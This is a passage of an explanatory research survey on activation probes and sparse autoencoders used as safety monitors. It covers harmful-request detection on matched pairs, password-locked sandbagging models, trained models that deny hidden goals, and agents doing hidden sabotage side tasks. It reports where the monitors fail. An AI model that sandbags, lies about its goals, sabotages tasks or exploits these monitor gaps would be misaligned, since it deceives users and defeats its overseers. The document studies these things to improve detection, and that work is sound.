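On the original passages, the Temporal SAE found the most reasoning. With the telltale words removed, Mean-Chunk's feature still caught 66 percent of the backtracking passages, while both token-level SAEs caught under 5 percent. This agrees with what Ma and colleagues found by adding words instead of removing them. The token-level features did well on ordinary examples because those examples contained the telltale words.

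The comparison between the two kinds of SAE is not entirely fair, because the removed words included those on which the two token-level SAEs' features had fired. No one searched for surface clues that Mean-Chunk's feature might rely on, and removing those might have hurt it just as much. All the passages came from a language model, which may write about changed plans in a recognisable style. The test also used only one feature for each relation, although a detector could combine several.

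Backtracking also seems to have been a favourable case. The researchers scored the two rewrites together by averaging the share of real relations caught and the share of wordplay correctly ignored. The ordinary SAE scored 46.6 percent and the Temporal SAE 25.9 percent, while three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2 and 64.0 percent. A detector that never fired would score 50 percent, because it would catch no relations and ignore all the wordplay. Both token-level SAEs did worse than that on these texts, and Joint-Chunk did only moderately better.

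### What averaging loses

Averaging removes most of the specific words and phrases that make a turn easy to recognise, which explains the gap between 74 and 95 percent in picking out a turn. This loss hardly matters for some purposes, but a safety monitor may need to find one instruction hidden in a long document, and averaging would dilute it.

Averaging activations before encoding them can erase a feature entirely, because an SAE discards whatever falls below the feature's threshold. Suppose a feature fires above 2, and the activations' component along its direction is 10 at one token and 0 at the other nine. The feature fires once if the SAE encodes each token separately. If the SAE encodes the average instead, the component is only 1, so the feature doesn't fire and no later pooling rule can recover it.

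Der and colleagues point out another drawback, which is that their average gives every position equal weight, though earlier studies found that models gather information at certain tokens, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence or the last token of a name. The average also isn't complete until the turn has ended, which is too late for a monitor meant to stop a reply halfway.

The turn-averaged SAE and the ordinary SAE each reconstruct the other's inputs poorly. When Der and colleagues applied the turn-averaged SAE to single tokens, its squared error was 1.8 times the squared size of the activations, which is worse than outputting zero for every activation. By the same measure, the ordinary SAE's error was 0.16 on single tokens and 0.36 on turn averages, compared with 0.10 for the turn-averaged SAE on turn averages. The nested SAE was almost as accurate as the specialised ones, with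 errors of 0.17 on single tokens and 0.12 on turn averages, so a single dictionary can cover both scales with little loss of accuracy. However, it was much worse at describing turns. Even with the better of two pooling rules, the judge preferred its list of features in only 31.5 percent of comparisons with the others.

### SAE features against plain probes

A monitor can use a probe trained on many SAE features instead of relying on a single one. This might work better than training a probe directly on the activations, since a probe that uses a few features, each standing for a concept, should need fewer labelled examples and be less easily misled by coincidental patterns in the data.

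Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to deciding whether one sentence implies another. For each probe, they selected up to 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They then used validation data to choose the best of several methods, with and without the SAE probe among the options. Including it slightly lowered the average score on new data, and it didn't help when examples were few or classes were imbalanced. In separate comparisons, SAE probes did no better than an ordinary probe when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, as with the French living rooms.

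An earlier study had found a small advantage for SAE features, and pooling explains part of the difference. When both methods saw only the last token, the SAE probe won on 2.2 percent of datasets. When the SAE probe could take each feature's maximum over the whole text, it won on 19.6 percent. But that comparison let one side read the whole text and the other only its end. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore added a probe that learns its own weights:

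$$s = \sum_t w_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_r e^{q \cdot x_r}}.$$

The vector $q$ sets the weight of each position, and $v$ is the direction the probe measures there. With this probe among the alternatives, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7 percent.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), two researchers at OpenAI, reached a more favourable conclusion in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They used a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about half a million features to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on each feature's maximum over the text generally beat probes on the last token's activations. The exception was film reviews when training examples were scarce, probably because the last token already summed up the sentiment and the other tokens added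 noise. Taking the maximum of raw activations, without an SAE, made probes worse.

Tillman and Mossing's results don't include a probe with learned weights, the kind that removed most of the SAE's advantage in the other study. They also found that SAE probes carried over less well to new kinds of text in two of four tests. With few training examples, the best method overall was to add a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and run an ordinary probe on the last token. This fits the J-lens experiments in which a property became readable only after somebody asked about it, but the method requires running the model again for every check.

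*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing all such disagreements to pooling. The studies also differ in how they select features, which classifier they use and what they compare it with, so a positive result in one and a negative result in another need not conflict.

With real language models, a poor score could also mean that the labels are wrong or that the model has no clean direction for the concept. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) rules out both explanations by building artificial activations from predefined features. It measures success with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The best SAE scored about 0.88, while plain probes, which had labels for every feature, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The directions were therefore detectable,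 but the SAE, which had no labels, recovered them imperfectly.

The best remaining argument for SAEs is that they can turn up something nobody was looking for, while a probe finds only what somebody has already labelled. In a dataset for telling human writing from text by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues found that one of the most useful SAE features fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, because the AI's texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They then ran their ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it also responded most to punctuation. The probe had learned the same accidental difference from its labels, but it had no list of features where a researcher could have noticed it.

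## Can a probe tell a harmful request from legitimate work on the same topic?

A probe for harmful requests can learn to detect something other than harm, just as the probe for ChatGPT's writing learned to respond to full stops. Most training sets contrast plainly harmful requests with everyday ones, such as cooking questions. The two classes therefore differ in topic, phrasing and source as well as in harm, and a probe can separate them by any of these.

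Wang and colleagues' probes, which flagged the question about killing a Python process, were at least 98.8 percent accurate on new requests from the collections used to train them, but they caught between 0 and 43 percent of malicious requests from two other collections. The researchers also had a language model replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. The probes called 63 to 92 percent of these innocent requests malicious. Rephrasing the innocent requests reduced the figure to 17 percent or less.

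The language models themselves did much better. When asked directly, three of them sorted harmful and harmless requests correctly at least 96 percent of the time. So the probes missed a distinction that the models could make, at least when asked.

These results are accuracies at a fixed threshold, so they don't show whether harmful requests still tended to score higher than harmless ones. The innocent rewrites also copy the form of a malicious request word for word, and hardly anybody would type them. In practice, a monitor is more likely to wrongly flag people doing legitimate work, such as a moderator who studies scams.

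### Seventy pairs

*The Entanglement Wall* by Schwarz tests whether a probe can tell harmful requests from legitimate work on the same topic. Since a probe can't detect intent or authorisation that the text doesn't reveal, Schwarz labels each request by the action it asks for, and counts authorisation only if the request mentions it. He doesn't label a request harmful just because it uses dangerous vocabulary, and he labels requests for help analysing, translating or moderating harmful material as harmless.

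Schwarz withholds his actual requests, but a mild example of a matched pair would be "Write five fake reviews for my café" and "Help me spot fake reviews of my café". The two requests share a topic and many of their words. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each by hand. He accepted 450 pairs in four groups. The main group has 70 pairs.

The probe is the simplest kind, a mean-difference probe, trained on broad data. It scores a single vector $x$ that combines the activations from a request:

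$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad s = d \cdot x.$$

Schwarz set the threshold so that 95 percent of harmful requests in a separate part of the broad data scored above it. He then applied the direction and threshold to the pairs without changing either. The table gives the results for the main group on five open models.

| Model | AUROC, broad data | AUROC, pairs | Harmful one scores higher | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged |
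|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 pairs | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The probes caught 94.3 to 100 percent of the harmful requests but also flagged 68.6 to 98.6 percent of the harmless ones. In the other three groups, the false-positive rate ranged from 46.5 to 100 percent.

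Alarming words alone don't explain this. Schwarz also ran the probes on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, the collection of misleadingly worded questions that includes the one about the Python process. Wang and colleagues' probes had often flagged these, but Schwarz's flagged at most 1.2 percent of them. A developer who checked false positives only on XSTest would have thought the probes were ready to use.

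### Good ranking without a usable threshold

In most pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner, but that doesn't produce a good threshold. For example, if the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 8 on one topic, 6 and 5 on a second, and 3 and 2 on a third, the probe ranks every pair correctly. But a threshold low enough to catch all three harmful requests also flags two of the harmless ones, and a threshold high enough to flag no harmless requests misses two harmful ones. Comparing every harmful request with every harmless one gives an AUROC of only 6/9, or 0.67.

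The trouble is that the score depends on the topic as well as on the action requested. A simple model of this is

$$s = t + \delta h + e,$$

where $t$ is a topic part that both requests in a pair share, $h$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and $e$ is everything else. If $t$ and $e$ follow bell curves with variances $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, then

$$\text{pair ranking} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2\sigma_e^2}}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2)}}\right).$$

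Comparing the two requests in a pair cancels the topic part, but a monitor that checks one request at a time can't make that comparison. With Schwarz's figures, these formulas imply that topic accounts for roughly 69 percent of the variance for Llama and 46 percent for the larger Qwen model. These estimates are rough because there are only 70 pairs.

Schwarz's own check supports the same conclusion. He swapped partners among pairs in the same broad category, so the two requests in each pair were no longer on exactly the same topic. For Llama, the share of pairs ranked correctly fell from 82.9 to 71.2 percent. It also fell for the other models, though the drop for the larger Qwen model was small enough to be due to chance.

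To check whether the old threshold was in the wrong place, Schwarz chose new thresholds on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every pair had been tested. The average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still 22.9 to 32.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Moving the threshold helps a good deal, but it leaves an error rate that few services would accept.

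### Other classifiers, and the verdict

Three other kinds of classifier, trained on the same broad data, made the opposite mistake and missed many harmful requests. Logistic regression, a support vector machine with curved boundaries and a small neural network flagged between 0 and 21.4 percent of the harmless requests in the main group, but caught only 20.0 to 67.1 percent of the harmful ones. Logistic regression on Mistral Small had the highest detection rate, catching 47 of 70 harmful requests and flagging 5 harmless ones. On every model, logistic regression also ranked requests better than the simple probe did. With refitted thresholds, its error was below 20 percent on four of the five models, so some of the failure comes from using a crude probe.

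Schwarz also trained two lexical baselines, one that counts words and one that counts short runs of characters. Their AUROCs were 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad data but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs. This confirms that vocabulary is nearly enough to solve the broad task. The results also favour the activation probes, which kept some useful ability to rank harmful requests above legitimate ones on the pairs, where the word counter was close to guessing.

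Schwarz calls the pattern the Entanglement Wall and set the criteria for it in advance. A probe had to do well on broad data, lose more than 0.10 in AUROC on the pairs, still rank pairs better than chance, and have an error above 20 percent after refitting. Each of these margins had to be larger than the statistical uncertainty. The probe also had to fail in at least one way at the original threshold, for instance by flagging too many harmless requests. The probes on Llama and the two Mistral models met all the criteria. The results for the two Qwen models were mixed because the probes' true error after refitting could be below 20 percent. For the larger Qwen model, the loss in AUROC was also too uncertain to meet the criterion.

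### The distinction is there to be found

The best evidence against a fundamental limit comes from changing the training data. Schwarz trained new probes on the matched pairs, using three of the models, and they reached an AUROC between 0.980 and 0.995 on held-out pairs. On two of the other groups, the same probes still scored between 0.930 and 0.982. Logistic regression did as well as the nonlinear classifiers, so a fixed direction can separate harmful from harmless requests on the same topic if the training examples require it to.

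It is less clear what this direction measures. A word counter trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, and adding the activation scores to a text-only classifier didn't improve it, so the pairs must still contain telltale words. Relying on those words may be reasonable, because they can express the requested action, as "spot" and "write" do in the two requests about fake reviews. But a word counter would presumably do poorly on a request that used unfamiliar words for the same action, and Schwarz's results don't show whether the matched probes would do any better.

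One method did well without training on any pairs. Schwarz collected 4,082 other requests in 43 categories, labelled each as harmful or harmless, and used about three quarters of them to fit a "whitened" version of the mean-difference probe. This divides out the ways in which requests vary anyway:

$$d = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}),$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how activations spread within each class.

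Suppose an activation has two independent numbers, one for topic and one for the requested action. The class averages differ by 2 on topic and 1 on action, and the variance within each class is 4 for topic and 0.25 for action. The plain probe uses the differences as weights, 2 and 1, so it mostly measures topic. The whitened probe divides each difference by its variance, giving weights of $2/4 = 0.5$ and $1/0.25 = 4$, so it mostly measures action. Now suppose the probes are tested on matched pairs, where only the action differs between the classes. If both numbers are normally distributed within each class, the AUROC would be 0.57 for the plain probe and 0.90 for the whitened one.

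On the main group, the real whitened probes ranked all 70 pairs correctly on each of the three models, with an AUROC between 0.945 and 0.974. At a threshold set on the collected requests, they caught 94 to 97 percent of the harmful requests and flagged 16 to 26 percent of the harmless ones. On the other groups, they caught 81 to 91 percent of the harmful requests and flagged 5 to 14 percent of the harmless ones. These results are far better than those of the original probes, but there are still too many false positives for a monitor that blocks requests by itself. Schwarz chose to test these thresholds after seeing how well the method ranked the pairs, so the results may somewhat overstate the probes' accuracy. The new probes also differed in how they pooled activations and formatted the request, so whitening may not account for all of the improvement.

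*AASE*, a monitoring framework on Google's research site, also trains on paired examples to separate safety signals from topic and style. It reports a perfect AUROC on one model with 9 billion parameters. Schwarz's first probes were also nearly perfect on broad data, so this score is weak evidence of that separation without a test on new kinds of pairs.

The models can also make the distinction when asked. Schwarz showed the largest Qwen model both requests in each of 151 pairs and asked which would be more harmful to fulfil. It chose correctly 97.7 percent of the time, while a probe on the same model ranked 87.4 percent of the pairs correctly.

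These results suggest that probes fail mostly because of the contrast they are trained on, and that the activations contain much of what a probe needs. But Schwarz used only synthetic pairs of single requests in English, and was the only person to label them. A language model that later checked the pairs agreed with 94 percent of the labels, but judged the two requests to have the same form in only 72 percent of pairs. The models tested have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and two had been altered to refuse less. Schwarz didn't test sparse autoencoder features, so it's unknown whether a good feature dictionary would separate topic from action without matched labels.

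### What 70 percent false positives would mean

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests on a sensitive topic, 10 of them harmful, and its probe catches 95 percent of the harmful requests but also flags 70 percent of the harmless ones. The best of Schwarz's original probes performed about this well.

The probe flags an average of 9.5 of the 10 harmful requests, but it also flags 6,993 (70 percent) of the other 9,990. About one flag in 740 is correct, so a flag raises the chance that a request is harmful only from 0.1 percent to 0.14 percent. If the service blocked every flagged request, it would turn away most of the moderators, researchers and worried café owners. If it sent flagged requests to a slower and better classifier instead, that classifier would have to read 70 percent of the traffic, so the probe would save little computation.

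The whitened probe on the smaller Qwen model caught 94.3 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 15.7 percent of legitimate ones, so it would give the same service about 9 correct flags and 1,570 false ones. That would still be too many false flags for blocking, but it might do for a first filter. Real traffic would also contain many easier requests, and it's impossible to tell from Schwarz's pairs how common the hard ones are.

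### Asking for evidence in more than one place

The way a probe combines tokens can also make it too sensitive to topic. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests about biological and chemical weapons. The existing probes raised false alarms over technical terms that experts in these fields also use in legitimate work, even though the training data included plenty of harmless biology. The researchers attribute this to the training rule, which gives most of the weight to a few high-scoring tokens.

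Their starting point is a probe that averages token scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. Call the average for the window ending at token $t$ $\bar z_t$. During training, the old rule gives each window a weight proportional to $e^{\bar z_t}$, so the highest window dominates. The new rule averages the $K = 8$ highest windows instead:

$$z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{top } K} \bar z_t.$$

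Suppose a harmless conversation about a crossword has one window that scores 8 and 100 that score 0, while a harmful conversation has eight windows that score 4 and 93 that score 0. The old weights give averages of about 7.7 and 3.3, so the crossword conversation scores higher. The new rule gives 1 and 4, so the harmful conversation scores higher.

By itself, this rule is weaker than it looks. The windows overlap, so a single extreme token raises 16 of them at once and could fill all eight places. He and colleagues therefore add a penalty for uneven scores. Let $p_t$ be a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger for higher-scoring windows, and let $\mu$ be the average score under these weights. The penalty is

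$$V = \frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar z_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}.$$

The penalty applies only to harmless training conversations, where it discourages sudden spikes. Harmful conversations can have real evidence in separate places, and applying the penalty to them too usually made the probe worse.

The gain was large in biology. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the new probe's detection rate was 35.55 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of strong existing probes that also work while the text is being written. He et al. mostly report a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1 and 10 percent. On this measure, guessing would score about 2 and a perfect detector 100. On a Llama model, averaging eight windows raised the score from 65.4 to 78.8, and adding the penalty raised it to 82.2. In chemistry, the two changes together added only 1.7 to 2.8 points, depending on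 the model.

The biology result combines two test sets, and the contrast between them resembles Schwarz's. One set compares attacks with harmless everyday chats, and on a Qwen model the new probe raised the score from 86.7 to 94.1. In the other set, the harmful and harmless conversations are both about biology, and the old probe scored only about 35 while the new one scored about 67. The new rule helped most where topic was least useful for separating harmful from harmless conversations, but the same-topic task remained much harder.

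The new probe's gain was smaller on a more direct test of vocabulary. The researchers had a language model write 448 clearly innocent prompts that use 64 alarming biological terms in settings such as crossword clues, translations and typo corrections. Every probe did worse on these than on the ordinary biology tests, and the new one beat the old one by 1.5 and 2.7 points of ordinary AUROC on the two models reported. A language model trained as a classifier also lost accuracy, so the weakness isn't limited to probes.

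Some evidence suggests that these probes detect more than spelling. A version trained only on English had an AUROC of 99.66 percent in other languages, compared with 99.88 percent in English. In another experiment, the researchers wrote the requests in letter codes that the model couldn't read, and the probe's AUROC fell to between 61 and 64 percent. After they taught the model the codes, the probe scored between 97 and 99 percent without retraining, so it must have used something the model had decoded. However, the probe could still be detecting technical vocabulary, which remains after translation or decoding.

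Requiring repeated evidence keeps one alarming word from deciding the outcome, but some errors remain. Most probes, including the new one, flagged players who wanted tips for a video game about spreading a disease. He et al. also report that performance falls in long professional conversations full of technical terms. A legitimate expert may use alarming words in every paragraph, and a probe can count that vocabulary in eight windows as eight pieces of evidence.

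### A million labelled pieces

If the training contrast is the main problem, a large and carefully labelled training set should help. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on about a million labelled pieces of conversation in which a model works on computer security. A language model divided each conversation into separate requests, actions and explanations, and labelled them using a fixed series of policy questions. Testing a network for weaknesses, for example, counts as harmful only if the purpose is malicious. The training set therefore included many legitimate and harmful uses of the same techniques. The probe's accuracy kept rising as the researchers added data, up to the full training set.

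They then applied the probe, with its threshold unchanged, to 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless single requests about security. The AUROC was 0.962. The probe caught 78.7 percent of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7 percent of the harmless ones. In the example with 10,000 requests, these rates would produce about 8 correct flags and 570 false ones. This probe also carries a memory from token to token, but a version without memory did almost as well on these requests, with an AUROC of 0.955. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the main probe flagged 0.56 percent.

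This is the best result so far for a threshold carried over to new requests on a sensitive subject, though the test is easier than Schwarz's. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and weren't matched in topic or form. Without a lexical baseline, it's hard to tell how much of the score comes from differences in wording.

One comparison in the main test data is closer to the matched-pair question. The probe flagged 0.8 percent of the pieces in conversations with no harmful content, but 21 percent of the pieces labelled harmless in conversations that contained some. Part of that gap could arise because the subject of the conversation raises the score of legitimate work. But when Alfano and colleagues read the flagged pieces, many seemed to contain harm that the labelling model had missed. They did not change the labels, so the false-positive rate on truly legitimate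 work in such conversations is unknown, though probably lower than 21 percent.

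## Can detectors tell deliberate failure and lying from honest error?

A wrong answer rarely shows whether the model could have done better, whereas a harmful request usually states the action it asks for. One test question lists several pieces of furniture and 11 musical instruments, five of them trombones, and asks how many instruments there are. A model called Cedar went through the list and answered 8, and a much weaker model also miscounted. Nothing in Cedar's reply suggests that the error was deliberate, but Cedar gives the correct answer when a password precedes the question.

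Cedar is a model organism for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's real ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained it to answer like the weaker model unless it sees the password. Cedar and the weaker model gave different wrong answers (the weaker model counted 6), but their replies look much alike, even though the weaker model made an honest error and Cedar was sandbagging. They differ in what each model could have answered, which a reader can't see in the transcript but a detector that reads activations might be able to pick up.

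### Knowing which answers were deliberate

Testing such a detector requires a separate way to know whether the model is failing deliberately. Comparing the model's scores with and without the password shows this for the model as a whole. Taylor and colleagues counted a model as sandbagging only if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test.

Comparing scores with and without the password still doesn't show which wrong answers were deliberate. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with the password and 50 without it. Of its 50 wrong answers without the password, about 20 are probably questions it would have missed anyway. A perfect detector of deliberate errors would flag only the other 30. Anyone who had labelled all 50 as sandbagging would conclude that the detector missed 40 percent of them.

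Hidden ability doesn't establish a motive either. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare an opossum that plays dead by reflex with a poker player who bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. It is harder to classify a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. A model trained to fail unless given a password may resemble the dog. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have no robust concept of themselves as underperforming. If so, a detector of strategic deception might be correct not to flag them.

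Many researchers instead use a prompt that tells a model to lie or gives it a reason to. The model may then treat the situation as fiction. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, a secret service agent has to tell the President whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said they were, but it also described its character's posture and gaze, as if writing a story.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim. By contrast, the message "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always ended the roles from MASK. If Gemini believes that it is Qwen, it isn't lying when it says so.

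Smith and colleagues find no complete solution to these problems. A researcher could ignore intent and look only for statements the model knows are false, but would still have to find out what the model believes. Labels based on the model's written reasoning would count deception as honest whenever the model didn't write it down. A researcher could also train a belief into the model, but would then have to check whether the training worked.

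In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They trained 13 of their own, some of which act on the belief that the user is a woman (or a man) but deny knowing the user's gender. To check that the belief was more than a trained reply, they asked the models to translate sentences such as "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective has to match the speaker's gender. The models acted on the belief in indirect tests like this 60 percent of the time with one base model and 78 percent with the other.

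This kind of check keeps the test from covering lies that nobody can detect, because researchers must detect a hidden belief in some setting to prove that the model holds it. A model's confession is not a safe substitute. Unmodified Llama 3.3 70B answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective, though nobody had given it one.

### A probe trained on two instructions

Much of the recent work starts from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the training texts are simple statements such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". Each statement appears twice as the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.

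The training data excludes the last five tokens of each statement, so it includes activations from "The blue whale is the" but not from the words that make the statement true or false. Logistic regression then uses these activations to predict which instruction preceded the statement. The detector scores a new reply by averaging the scores of its tokens.

The scored words are the same in both classes, so a word counter given only the reply would do no better than chance. But because only the instruction differs, "intends to deceive" and "has been told to play a deceptive person" have the same labels throughout training, and the data can't determine which of them the probe learns.

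The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests that included sandbagging and concealing insider trading. Bajwa and Poesio note that these results came from Llama 3.3 70B and that logistic regression did best at separating deceptive replies from unrelated conversations. Honest answers to similar questions are a more relevant comparison for detecting deliberate errors, and the different kinds of probe separated deceptive replies from those about equally well.

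The choice of threshold also affected the published results. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the detector uses the average score of each reply. With the threshold corrected to give 1 percent false positives on ordinary chats, the detector caught 73.2 percent of deceptive replies on a role-playing test, down from 96 percent.

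### Two thousand probes

To find out what makes such a probe work, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 of them on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. They varied the pair of instructions, the statements, the layer and the choice of tokens, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. They later repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
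|---|---|---|
| System prompts (the two instructions) | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Statements used for training | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend partly on how many options each factor had. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 pairs of prompts but tried only three layers on Gemma and five ways of choosing tokens. Still, the same method for building a probe can evidently produce very different detectors when a sentence or two of instruction changes.

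With the original instructions, the probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model is prompted to lie, but only 0.518 on sandbagging. On a MASK test about known facts, its AUROC was 0.374, so the probe tended to score honest replies higher than lies.

One possible reason is that the probe may flag replies that don't fit the model's role. In one conversation, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained with instructions about overt lying scored the same answer as honest.

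Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies. Using the best type for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797. AUROC rose to 0.697 on the MASK test with instructions about lying under pressure, and to 0.657 on sandbagging with instructions about concealment. Choosing the best type after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain, but chance doesn't explain all of it. The best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half in 45 percent of trials, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance.

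Even 0.657 is a poor score for detecting sandbagging, and far below the result on Llama. One model is nearly eight times the size of the other, and each produced its own replies, so the gap could come from the probe or from how the smaller model underperforms. The activations did contain the necessary information, since probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, although these probes could also have learned the quirks of each dataset.

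### Lies that no prompt asks for

A dangerous model would presumably lie without being told to. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested the Apollo probe and one of their own on their 13 trained models. For their own probe, they follow up by asking the model "did you lie in the last message?" and read the activation where it answers yes or no. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

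| Probe | Prompted lies about trivia | Trained models | AUROC on trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The AUROCs show that the scores still contained some information, but the detectors used it poorly at the thresholds the researchers had set on ordinary chats. A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning reached 0.82. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases where the reasoning mentioned the hidden belief.

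The drop could have come from the training or from the kind of lie. To separate these, the researchers gave an unmodified model the secret about the user's gender through its system prompt. The Apollo probe did no better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it didn't recognise this kind of lie even when the secret came from a prompt. The did-you-lie probe did well on the prompted model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90, but had trouble when the secret came from training.

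### A broader training set

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report much better results on most of the same trained models. They don't try to detect intent. Their target is a knowing falsehood, which they define as a reply that asserts at least one statement $s$ for which

$$\text{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C),$$

meaning that model $M$, given everything before the reply ($C$), believes that $s$ is false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: the conversation clearly supports it, the model states it once an incentive to say otherwise is gone, or the model's training depended on it. A falsehood is contextual if the conversation alone exposes it and introspective otherwise. Misleading statements that are true don't count.

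Hollinsworth and colleagues' training set, FIBS, has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. In most of them, a truthful or false answer precedes a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the model replies yes or no. The reply is a lie if it is "yes" after a false answer or "no" after a truthful one. The label depends on both the answer and the reply, just as the mismatch in the cake example depends on both belief and statement. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the two labels, controlled for conversation length and number of messages, and estimated that 0.74 percent of the labels were wrong.

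They trained four kinds of probe on this data. The simplest averages linear probes from six layers at a single token, so it is token-level. The most complex, the axial probe, is a small transformer that compares activations across layers and across the tokens of the last exchange, so it is not. In most tests the researchers add a follow-up question and write the model's answer themselves, once as a lie and once as the truth. If $f$ is the probe's score, they use

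$$s = f(\text{lying answer}) - f(\text{truthful answer}).$$

Anything that raises both scores equally, such as an alarming topic, cancels out.

The sabotage tests use agents that work through a task with software tools. In some runs, the researchers also instructed the agent to do a hidden side task that the user hadn't requested. A language model identified the first step toward the side task. That step and all later ones count as sabotage, while earlier steps and all steps of honest runs count as harmless. After each step, the probes score possible answers to a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?"

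On the SHADE-Arena tests, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions. On the BashArena tests, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was larger at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor using Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

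The comparison isn't quite even, because the text monitors didn't have access to the agent's reasoning or system prompt, while the probes read activations that could reflect the agent's instructions. A probe could do well partly by detecting that the agent had a side task. The harmless steps from before the sabotage partly control for this, because the agent already had the same instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues also note that the commercial models they tried as monitors blocked many requests, which lowered those monitors' scores.

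The more complex probes did only slightly better on most of the larger agents, where all four kinds scored within 0.05 of each other. Kimi K3 was the exception. On it, the single-token linear probe scored 0.89 and the two probes that read many positions scored 0.98. So a token-level detector can find a good deal of sabotage, at least when a well-chosen question prompts the model to gather the evidence into one place.

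### The same denial from two models

The most direct test of lying uses two trained models that both deny having the same hidden goal, which only one of them has. Once the models' reasoning is removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so no reader could tell which denial is false. The axial probe separated the false denials from the honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At its threshold, it flagged 94 percent of the lies and 3 percent of the honest denials.

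Two models could also differ in ways unrelated to lying, so it helps that the researchers made comparisons within each of eight models too, asking about goals the model had and goals it didn't have. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight and just above 0.80 for the two with a secret about gender. Before testing, the researchers discarded lies that a reader of the model's reasoning didn't recognise and honest denials that the reader mistook for lies, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

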